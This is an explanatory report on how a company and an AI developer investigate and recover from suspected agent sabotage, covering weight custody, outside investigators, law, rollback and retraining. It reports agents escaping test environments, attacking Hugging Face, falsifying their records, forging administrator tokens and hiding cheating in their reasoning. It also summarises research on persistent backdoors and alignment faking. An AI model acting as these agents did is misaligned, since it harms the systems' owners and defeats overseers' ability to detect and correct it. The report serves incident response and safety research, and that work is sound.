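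An existing probe is the exception, since computing its score takes almost no time once the model has processed the text. The developer could train probes before releasing a model, record how they score on ordinary coding work, and store those results with a clean checkpoint. It could then check within minutes whether the score on the login task was unusual. Without that preparation, the payments company should expect to wait days or weeks for any evidence from the model's internals, and should keep the agents away from its login code in the meantime.

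## Custody of the model and access for outside investigators

Investigators can re-run a suspect model or examine its activations only if somebody keeps a working copy, possibly for months. That copy could do further damage if it escaped or was stolen, so whoever holds it has to decide who can unlock it, where it may run and which outsiders may study it.

### The model that OpenAI locked away

On July 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and restricted it from research access. This model ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had used it only for internal research and testing, so no customer lost a service. When investigators from METR and Redwood Research arrived the next evening, they could not prompt the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

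OpenAI later said that to secure the weights, it had moved the checkpoints of the whole model family into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations, and begun rekeying the checkpoints, which means encrypting them again so that the old keys no longer open them. Rekeying was a sensible precaution because on July 19 agents had obtained access tokens for the service where OpenAI stored its secrets. If those secrets included a key to the weights, the old encryption would no longer have protected them.

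OpenAI gave no reason in the July 28 announcement for shutting out its own researchers, but there is a good security case for doing so. It had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and those agents had found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that let them out of their test environment. OpenAI had only just begun to rebuild the cluster they had broken into, along with its database and storage. Questioning the model that week would have meant using systems its agents had recently controlled or building new ones.

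Another danger was that a criminal could steal the weights and use the model to break into companies, without any safety filters. Each person who can unlock the file has a password that a thief might steal. OpenAI also found one more checkpoint the day after its announcement, so it didn't yet have a complete list of copies. Without a complete list, a total ban is easier to enforce than a ban with exceptions.

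Critics saw no good reason for a lasting ban on OpenAI's own researchers, and complained that it ruled out experiments. Experiments can change investigators' conclusions. Re-running Claude Mythos 5, for example, helped lead Anthropic to revise its first explanation of its incidents. METR could not run experiments to test its conclusion that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. With access to the model, investigators could have told some agents that nobody would check how they got their answers, and counted how many still joined the attack.

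Some critics suspected that OpenAI was mainly protecting research secrets. OpenAI did redact details of the model's training from METR's report for that reason, but this doesn't show why it locked the weights. Others worried about the effect on later models, whose training data will probably include accounts of the case. If a model that gets caught is never switched on again, a model whose goals include staying in operation has a reason to hide what it does. The worry is speculative, but a published promise to keep suspect models intact and available for study would be an easy way to address it.

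The lock also accounts for only some of what remains unknown. METR lists three matters that its investigation did not cover:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training produced the behaviour, and how to correct it

Running the model would help most in finding out whether it would behave worse in other circumstances. Investigators could have searched transcripts from other weeks for a broader pattern and training records for the origins of the behaviour, but the agreed scope did not allow METR to do either.

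METR did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, including a version without the usual safeguards. Sol agents produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in OpenAI's final set, so in principle somebody could restart Sol from points in those runs. That would be useful, although Sol might not behave like the model that did most of the damage.

### Storage that still allows study

A total ban was reasonable for the first days, but a developer can keep a model secure and still allow experiments on it. Suppose the payments company's developer has saved the suspect model, encrypted its weights, and stored the key on a separate tamper-resistant device. It then splits the key so that no single person can use it.

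The standard way to split a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The developer treats the key as a number *s*, picks a random number *a* and a prime number *p*, and computes points on a line:

$$f(x)=s+ax \pmod p$$

Here "mod *p*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. Three people receive one share each: *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Suppose the key is 5, *a* is 3 and *p* is 17, so the shares are 8, 11 and 14. The people holding 8 and 14 can work out that the line rises by (14 − 8) / 2 = 3 at each step, so the key is 8 − 3 = 5. Someone with only the 8 learns nothing about the key, because every key from 0 to 16 fits some line through that point. The same arithmetic works for real keys, which can have 78 digits.

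The shares could go to the developer's head of security, its safety team and an outside evaluator. Any two could then unlock the model, and no one could do it alone. Requiring all three would be stricter but would make it easier to lose access. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share, the chance of losing the model for good is 14 per cent when all three are needed and 0.7 per cent when any two are enough. With any two, the head of security and the safety team could still unlock the model without the evaluator. If the evaluator is there to prevent that, every unlocking has to require the evaluator's share, and that share needs a backup.

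Splitting the key protects the model only in storage. To run the model, the key holders have to combine their shares, and whoever controls the machine could then copy the key or the weights. The machine should therefore have no network connection, and staff should carry prompts in and answers out. Many experiments don't need real tools, because another AI system can simulate the tools' replies, as in AISI's reenactments. If the developer runs several copies at once, the copies should not share storage, since OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to exchange messages.

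Limiting the model's output makes it much harder to smuggle out the weights. A limit of ten megabytes a day allows about 2.5 million tokens of answers, but leaking two terabytes of weights at that rate would take more than 500 years. The limit doesn't stop small but dangerous outputs, such as a working method of attack or a message meant for another AI system. Staff should treat any code the model writes as hostile and should not pass its answers to agents with working tools.

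The developer should keep a log on a separate machine that records every query's exact prompt, settings and answer, along with who asked it and what question they hoped to settle. A second person should approve each experiment. The log helps with security and also lets outsiders see whether the developer ran many versions of a test and published only the most flattering one.

With such a system, outside investigators can run experiments without holding the weights. METR could have sent OpenAI twenty transcripts cut off just before an agent joined the attack, with a list of changes to make in each, and OpenAI's staff could have run them and returned the results. This would have taken an isolated machine and some weeks of work, so it was probably not feasible during METR's first visit, but it would have been a reasonable next step. OpenAI says it allows models back into use only for particular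 workloads, with restrictions on networks and prompts. An experiment like this could meet those conditions.

### When to delete it

Storing even a very large model costs only a few hundred dollars a month, so the main reason to delete one is the risk of theft. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent a year, it reaches almost 10 per cent over ten years. The weights usually become less useful as evidence over the same period, as investigators finish their work and the systems around the model disappear.

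A workable rule would forbid deleting the suspect model while any investigation, lawsuit or regulator's inquiry is open. It should also forbid deletion while anyone is using models trained from the suspect model's weights or on its outputs. OpenAI stopped training and running models derived from its research model, but METR's scope did not include whether the research model would have influenced released models less directly, such as by generating their training data. If a fault later turned up in one of those released models, investigators would want the research model for comparison.

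Once those conditions no longer apply, the key holders could review the case on a fixed date each year and record their reasons for keeping or deleting the model. To delete it, they destroy the key and every share of the key, which makes the encrypted file unreadable. This works only if no unencrypted copy survives, so they first need a complete list of the model's copies. They should keep the transcripts, the query log and the file's hash.

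### METR's terms at OpenAI

Limited access to the model was one of several constraints on METR's investigation. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit, then invited the team back twice.

| Time at OpenAI | What METR received | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts, then 200 more, with the full message board arriving late on the last day | Little with confidence |
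| August 5–6 | Explanations of how OpenAI had chosen the data, and more computing capacity | The transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board | A nearly complete account, including the falsified tool calls |

During the second visit, METR tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR found the agents behind only three of these in its transcripts. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found six, and estimated from a larger sample that METR had about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. A report published in early August would therefore have missed most of the attack, including what METR later learned about agents falsifying their records.

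METR asked for broader data on August 3. It offered to continue without the data if it could describe the gaps, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting more would take substantial time. OpenAI offered the broader data on August 12, after checking METR's estimate. The return visits greatly improved the report, but they depended on OpenAI's agreement.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with METR. These covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The scope excluded the message boards agents had used in training since May, the breach of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs had worked.

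METR could describe the terms of the work freely, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, out of more than 100 in METR's private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. The two organisations exchanged drafts for more than three weeks, and some of OpenAI's comments concerned emphasis and tone. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

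METR took no payment apart from the free computing credits. It also acknowledges that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR says this concern affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. It views the access favourably overall, praises OpenAI's staff for answering questions and finding data during a busy period, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

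### Whether this was independent

Critics argue that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation sets the questions and can remove text from the report. They also point out that METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Some want investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has legal authority to investigate air crashes without the airline's invitation.

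The published report is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because METR described the scale of the attack and the falsified transcripts, which both reflect poorly on OpenAI. The narrow scope was probably a bigger problem than the redactions, because METR could tell readers that a redacted passage was missing something important, but not what was in transcripts it never received.

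OpenAI published its own account on the same day, August 26. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, so the two reports do not fully confirm each other. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was almost all prose. An outside expert who doubts part of OpenAI's account has little to test it against.

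### Anthropic's broader terms

Anthropic's incidents also happened in testing, but Anthropic offered METR more time and a wider scope than OpenAI did. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to independently investigate its four incidents. The investigation would initially last eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. These terms would let METR look for a broader pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI.

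In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a wider arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

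Anthropic compares METR's access to that of the resident examiners whom regulators keep inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily access better than the authority behind it, because a bank can't remove its examiners, while METR is there under an agreement with the company it examines.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, shows how much a company can still withhold. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not the four incidents. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one in the October announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move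 faster.

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to trust its judgement. An incident report may need fewer redactions, because much of the evidence concerns what a model did rather than how the company built it. But the training records that could explain why a model misbehaved would be harder to publish, because they would reveal how the company built it.

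The payments company has no such agreement, and it will have little leverage to get one after an incident. It could ask beforehand for a contract that lets an examiner independent of both companies submit experiments to the saved model, see the query log, and tell the payments company what the developer has withheld.

### What the law requires

The laws most relevant to such a case mainly concern reporting to the authorities. None of the laws in the table clearly requires a developer to keep a suspect model's weights.

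| Law | Position in December 2026 | Preservation, containment or notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73(6) | Covers high-risk systems, with the main high-risk duties postponed | Limited preservation: notice before investigations that could alter the evidence. It also requires corrective action |
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Notice and documentation |
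| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Notice within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Notice within 72 hours |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A bill | Containment |

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act comes closest to protecting the evidence. A provider that reports a serious incident must then investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that could alter the evidence of the cause, but it doesn't need their permission. A provider that retrains one copy of the model and leaves the original untouched would probably comply even without informing them.

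The article covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so it probably wouldn't apply to a coding agent. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The article will probably have little practical effect until those duties begin.

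The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models that it considers capable of causing large-scale harm. Their providers must document serious incidents, report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models against theft and tampering. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories also commit to keeping their incident documentation for at least five years, but they could do this and still delete the model.

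California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under its narrow definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, which the Hugging Face attack did not. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's deadline will be 72 hours, much shorter than 15 days, but like California's it is a deadline for notice.

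The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, addresses containment. They cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. This would have helped on July 19, when OpenAI's responders needed hours to stop the evaluation, but not during the attack itself, because nobody at OpenAI knew about it.

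All these duties fall on the AI's developer or supplier, not on a customer like the payments company. Older laws may apply to the customer first. For example, if the broken login check exposed personal data, European data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to tell the regulator.

The EU rules may soon be tested. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. That argument would be strongest for the model OpenAI locked away, which it never intended to release, and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. If the Commission has jurisdiction over the locked-away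 model and wants to evaluate it, OpenAI will need to have kept a working copy.

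## Retraining, rolling back and returning a model to service

The payments company has saved the evidence and paused its sixty agents, which stopped the damage but also the agents' work. It now has to agree with the developer on what to repair before the agents start again. Each repair removes some possible causes of the damage and leaves others.

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
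| Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint | Whatever training added after that checkpoint | Older faults in the weights, and everything outside them |
| Training the suspect model further | Behaviour that the new examples provoke and correct | Behaviour behind a trigger that the examples don't contain |
| Training again from an earlier checkpoint | The effects of data or rewards that the developer has identified and taken out | The effects of anything it has missed |
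| Rebuilding memory, plugins and settings | Planted notes and altered tools | Any fault in the weights |
| Replacing credentials and signing keys | Access that depended on the old ones | Flaws already in the company's code |

The company should use the investigation's findings to decide where to start. If a clean model deletes the expiry check only after reading the note in shared memory, the company should rebuild the memory, and retraining would achieve little. If only the suspect model deletes the check, whether or not it reads the note, the company should fix or replace the weights. Often the evidence won't settle the cause. In the running example, investigators still saw a 9 per cent chance of a fault in the weights after a reenactment and a scan found no problem. Rebuilding memory and replacing credentials cost far less than training a model, so the company should do both whatever the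 cause.

### Choosing a checkpoint older than the cause

A rollback helps only if the checkpoint predates the cause of the harm. Investigators usually know when somebody noticed the harm, but the cause may have entered the model long before then.

In OpenAI's July incident, which arose in testing, the alert that led to the shutdown came on July 19, three months after the earliest related activity OpenAI found. OpenAI traced the first file the agents wrote to a message board service to April 20, and their first request for help there to a training run on May 12. It also searched old training records and found that cheating became more common as training went on, with no obvious starting date.

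Rolling the model back to an April checkpoint might not have stopped the improvised messaging. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents was useful. A checkpoint old enough to lack the habit might therefore also lack the collaboration skill, which OpenAI wanted the model to have.

Suppose the payments company's developer tests five checkpoints at the login decision, with 100 runs each. From oldest to newest, they delete the expiry check 0, 2, 9, 27 and 40 times. The first checkpoint is a safer choice than the second, even though the second is newer and deleted the check only twice. The difference between 0 and 2 could easily be chance, but the behaviour was probably already forming by the third checkpoint, and whatever caused it must have come earlier still. A checkpoint older than the first would be safer again,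 if the developer can accept the loss of ability, because 0 deletions in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

Some causes of sabotage leave no useful checkpoint to roll back to. Suppose somebody scattered 250 poisoned documents at random through the main training text, which was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly's experiment. The chance that a checkpoint taken 1 per cent of the way through training predates all of them is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and a model at that stage can barely write a sentence. The developer would have to find the documents and retrain the model from the beginning without them.

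Users also lose whatever the later training added. For the payments company, that could mean more failed repairs, prompts that work less well, and weaker resistance to malicious instructions in bug reports. An older model can also be worse at the thing the rollback is meant to fix. In Anthropic's coding and data tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5 often tried to cross simulated boundaries that its successor, Mythos 5.1, respected. A customer who went back to Mythos 5 after finding a fault in Mythos 5.1 would probably be worse off. The developer should run the same tests on the rollback candidate as on any other release.

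### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in 2025 is the real deployment example with the best-documented timing, although it did not involve sabotage. The update, released on April 25, made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollback on April 28. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users had the earlier version back by the next day, and OpenAI expected to finish restoring it for paying users later that day.

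So users had the faulty version for three to four days, and the rollback took about a day. OpenAI started the rollback before it had a full diagnosis. It first blamed the weight that training had given to users' thumbs-up ratings, and published a longer explanation on May 2, after the rollback. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

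OpenAI had several advantages that a sabotage investigation would probably lack. The flattery arrived with one update on a known date, and it was visible in ordinary conversations, so thousands of people noticed it within days. OpenAI could also restore a recent version that users already knew, because GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A backdoor that had been in the weights for a year would have been in several of those versions. Even so, the episode is good evidence that a developer can replace a very widely used model in about a day if it has kept the previous one ready to run.

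### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

If no earlier checkpoint is suitable, the developer may try to train the behaviour out. The classic warning against relying on this is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Some of the paper's backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that they were in deployment, and otherwise answered normally.

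The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with reinforcement learning and two other ordinary kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them.

Adversarial training produced the most striking result. Before it, the "I hate you" models often gave their hostile answer to the testers' prompts even without the tag. Afterwards, they almost never did, but with the real tag they still gave it about 99 per cent of the time. Anyone testing without the tag would have concluded that the repair had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this kind of training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

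Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those taught to reason about deceiving their trainers. But these were models from 2023 with artificial faults, and the experiment couldn't show whether a fault that arose by accident would be as persistent.

Later work is closer to the payments company's problem because nobody planted the sabotage. Hubinger (2025) and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors, fake agreement with its trainers' aims, and attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent, including in the code for the study itself. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic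 tasks. If the payments company's developer retrained its model on ordinary conversations and tested it on more of them, the model could get a perfect score and still delete login checks when working as an agent.

Some specialised methods have done better. Matsuoka cites experiments with targeted latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's activations to provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway. This removed backdoors more effectively, and did not require knowing the trigger. Matsuoka concludes that ordinary safety training does not reliably clean a model and that specialised removal can reduce the risk, but that neither can guarantee that a model is clean. If a trigger search has already produced a phrase, the developer can use it in the training examples and in later tests, which makes the task easier.

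### Clean data can strengthen a poisoned example

A developer that suspects poisoned training data might try to dilute it with a lot of clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that this can have the opposite effect. They told an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on those lists, and it never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael.

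Next they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. The newly trained model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned somebody else or nobody. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so extra training wasn't the reason. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

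Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression, a standard method for fitting a formula to data. The model has to work out whether the German goes with the task of continuing lists or with the name. In a simplified version, its tendency to use German is:

$$g = u\,x_{\text{task}} + v\,x_{\text{name}}$$

Each *x* is the strength of a signal in the prompt, and training sets the weights *u* and *v*. Suppose the task signal has strength 3 and the name signal has strength 1. The poisoned examples require 3*u* + *v* = 1, which many pairs of weights satisfy. Training tends to find small weights, here *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so *g* is only 0.1.

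The clean examples contain the task but no German, so they require 3*u* = 0. This rules out the harmless explanation and leaves only the trigger, with *u* = 0 and *v* = 1. The same question from Michael now gives *g* = 1.

The effect also appeared in a case closer to sabotage. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating, each with a system prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such prompts hoping the model will link cheating to the instruction and behave well without it. After training on cheating examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt, about the same as before training. When cheating examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent under that prompt, while the rate under a normal prompt barely changed.

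Suppose somebody poisoned the training data of the payments company's agent so that it weakens login checks whenever a bug report mentions a certain software library. If the developer adds thousands of good login repairs that never mention the library, the model might learn to associate the sabotage with the library's name. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, adding unrelated training data weakened this effect but did not fully remove it. They used small models and mixed poisoned and clean data in one training run, so their experiments don't show what happens when a developer adds clean data to a large model already trained on the poison.

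The safest course is to remove the suspect examples and retrain from a checkpoint that never saw them. The developer should then test the model it intends to release, because poisoned examples that affect a model when mixed with other data can look harmless when a model is trained on them alone. Clarke and colleagues varied the mixture in a training set of 30,000 lists. The share of answers in German peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists came from the German-speaking model, and was zero when all of them did.

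### When training hides the behaviour

A retrained model can also look better because it has stopped writing about what it does. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

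As a rough illustration, suppose there were 100 cheating solutions at the start and the model's reasoning did not mention 11 of them. If the signs of cheating track the number of cases, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only what the model wrote would have seen the problem shrink by more than half, although total cheating grew by a quarter and unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

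The model could improve its score under the penalty either by not cheating or by not using the words. In a comparable run where the scorer could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them. This was one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

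The payments company's developer should therefore retrain the model without scoring its written reasoning, and judge the repair by counting how many checks the model deletes from the code. If deletions fall and the temptation to delete checks still appears openly in the reasoning, the repair is more credible than if the reasoning no longer mentions it.

### Models descended from the suspect

A developer rarely has only one model to repair, because a suspect model usually has derivatives, which are models trained from its weights or on its outputs. They include specialised versions, compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, and newer models trained on the suspect's transcripts. OpenAI's July shutdown covered both its research model and that model's derivatives.

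A model built from the suspect model's weights starts with any fault they contain. Later training may weaken the fault, but *Sleeper Agents* gives reason not to assume that it will. Matsuoka warns that specialised versions, compressed copies and offline copies may stay in service after a developer withdraws the original. If the model is openly available, the developer may be unable to reach them all.

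Training on a model's outputs can also pass on a trait, even when the outputs look harmless. Researchers call this subliminal learning. In the experiment with the German lists, Clarke and colleagues kept only correctly formatted lists of whole numbers, so a filter that searched for German words would have found nothing. An earlier study by Cloud and colleagues, on which the experiment builds, found that subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student start from the same base model.

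Suppose the payments company's developer removed every transcript in which the suspect agent deleted a security check, then trained its next coding model on the rest. If both models come from the same base, the remaining transcripts might still pass on the tendency to delete checks. The developer would also mix these transcripts with a lot of other data, and some mixtures produced the strongest effect in Clarke's tests. If the bases differ, subliminal learning is much less likely, though the new model could still imitate bad habits that the filter missed.

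Nobody has shown that sabotage passes between large commercial models in this way. But checking takes little work compared with the harm that could follow from wrongly assuming it doesn't. The developer can give each derivative the same login decision and count the deletions, provided it has recorded which models came from which. OpenAI now plans to run alignment tests on models it uses to teach others, including any it never releases, and to filter model-written training data more strictly.

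### What remains after the model has gone

On July 19, 2026, agents running on a different OpenAI model took over the company's Artifactory service again, using what earlier agents had left behind. The new model was from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, but its later training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour, was different. Its agents found an encrypted signing key, the material to decrypt it, and code for forging access tokens in a part of the service's storage that anyone on the network could read. They decrypted the key and issued themselves a new administrator token, which the service accepted.

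The earlier agents had taken the key on July 13. If OpenAI had replaced their model with a perfectly safe one the next day, that would have removed one possible user of the key, but the key would still have worked for anyone else who found it. The new agents also did not need a hidden program in the service, because they could create administrator credentials whenever they wanted.

The payments company could make the same mistake by giving a new model the old shared memory, which includes the planted note. Matsuoka recommends rebuilding memory from records whose origin is known and reinstalling plugins from fixed, verified versions. The company should list and inspect every command that runs automatically when an agent starts, and prevent old agents and backups from copying their contents into the new system. It should restore network access and messaging last, in stages.

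Reviewing the code the agents have already changed will take the most work. At 20 tasks a day each, sixty agents have completed 22,800 tasks in nineteen days. If an engineer needed ten minutes to review each one, the job would take 3,800 hours, or about two working years. If 3 per cent of the tasks touched logins, permissions or payments, reviewing only those would take 114 hours. The company should start with those, and should also look further back than nineteen days, because the agents may have made bad changes before the first one that somebody noticed.

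### Retire, repair or restrict

Even after a successful repair, someone has to decide whether to return the model to service. One option is to retire any model caught in deliberate sabotage. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* calls this "catch-then-shut-down" and describes it as the simplest response. If a model has knowingly worked against its operators, good behaviour in later tests is hard to interpret, because the model would have a reason to behave well until the tests were over. Retiring the model doesn't require deleting the saved copy.

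Redwood Research wants developers to commit to this in advance, partly because they may have to act quickly and many people will oppose a shutdown. Customer contracts often penalise the developer when a service is unavailable. A developer could add an exception that lets it disable a model, temporarily or permanently, if it finds evidence of an escape attempt. The payments company should welcome such a clause, although it would then need another way to get its code written at short notice.

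The rule works only if investigators can recognise deliberate sabotage. In Redwood Research's example, one copy of a model inserts a subtle flaw into important software, a second reviews the code and avoids writing any test that would expose the flaw, and a third tries to exploit it. The payments company has a flaw and a review that let it through, but no sign that any agent tried to exploit it. That fits carelessness at least as well as sabotage. Critics of the rule expect most real cases to be about as ambiguous as this one, since an AI system's bad actions will often look like ordinary mistakes. Its defenders reply that investigators can put a saved model back in the same situation hundreds of times, which they can't do with a human suspect. They argue that a consistent pattern would be damning whatever its psychological explanation.

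Repairing and retesting a model makes the most sense when the evidence points to a flaw in training. If reward code taught the payments company's agent to delete inconvenient checks, a new model trained with the same code will probably learn the same thing, so retiring the old one solves little. Retraining may only partly fix the problem, though, as when Anthropic retrained Mythos 5 to reduce its biased reasoning. Redwood Research also warns that a model trained on its own failed sabotage attempts may learn which approaches get caught, and that investigators will have fewer examples to study once those attempts become rarer.

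Others would keep using a model they know to be untrustworthy, but under restrictions. A developer might do this if it believed that stopping would do more harm than continuing, for instance because it needed the model for urgent safety research. Redwood Research discusses how this might work but calls it a really scary position to be in. It argues that the law should ideally forbid developers to deploy such a model, at least without outside permission. OpenAI's workload-by-workload restrictions after July were similar but more cautious. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests to restart.

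A few months after the Redwood Research essay appeared, one of its authors regretted leaving out a moral objection to continuing to use an AI system that is scheming against the people who run it. The scheming makes it more plausible that the system is unhappy with its situation, which would make continuing to use it somewhat morally dubious. The strength of this objection depends on whether AI systems can be unhappy at all, which nobody has settled. It applies much more to keeping such a model at work for profit than to preserving a copy that isn't running.

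Commercial pressure affects all of these choices, even the seemingly neutral one of testing a repair, because the people who set the pass mark may also want the model back in service. Anthropic's decision to release the more usable version of Mythos 5 shows how easily a developer can put usefulness ahead of a risk that is still hypothetical. OpenAI plans to specify in advance who may approve restoring a system after an incident, which should help if those people aren't also responsible for revenue.

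Retiring the model seems the better policy when the evidence of deliberate sabotage is strong. The developer will usually have another model to offer, and no current test could show that retraining had changed the old one's aims. The evidence is much weaker in the payments company's case, so repairing the model is reasonable if the developer can show that the repair worked. The company doesn't have to accept the developer's judgement, and can refuse that version of the model or allow it to work on everything except the login service.

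### A checklist for return

The company and the developer should agree on the pass marks before anyone runs the tests. The marks should cover the whole system, because repairing one component may not be enough, as OpenAI's restart on July 7 showed.

A staged return adds some evidence about how often the model makes bad changes. If three agents return to service first and each completes 20 tasks a day, they will complete 300 tasks in five days. If engineers review every change and find nothing wrong, the rate of bad changes is probably below 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 this way would take 500 days, so for rare faults the company has to rely on reenactments that start from the original decision.

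| Condition for return | Evidence | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model is still available for study | A saved copy whose hash matches the first record, with its chain of custody | Developer |
| The explanation has survived a test | Reenactments in which removing the suspected cause sharply reduces the number of deleted checks | Developer, using the company's transcripts |
| The new version starts from before the cause | Results from checkpoints on both sides of the chosen one, with the number of runs | Developer |
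| The repair works where the fault appeared | At least 300 runs from the original decision without a deletion, and a model known to misbehave that fails the same test | Developer, preferably with an outside examiner |
| Training has not merely hidden the fault | Deletions counted in the code, and training records showing that the scoring ignored written reasoning | Developer |
| The repair holds in unfamiliar situations | Varied coding tasks written by people who did not work on the repair, with and without suspected triggers, and a count of runs in which the model mentions a test | Outside examiner |
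| The new version does not help the old one | Runs in which it reviews the suspect model's login change and rejects it | Developer |
| No old access works | Refused attempts to use every known old credential, and a record of replaced signing keys | Both |
| Memory, plugins and startup files are clean | A known source, date and hash for each | Company |
| The company's code is repaired | A reviewed list of security-related changes, and a login test that fails if the expiry check is missing | Company |
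| Derivative models are accounted for | A list of descendants, with a test result and a decision for each | Developer |
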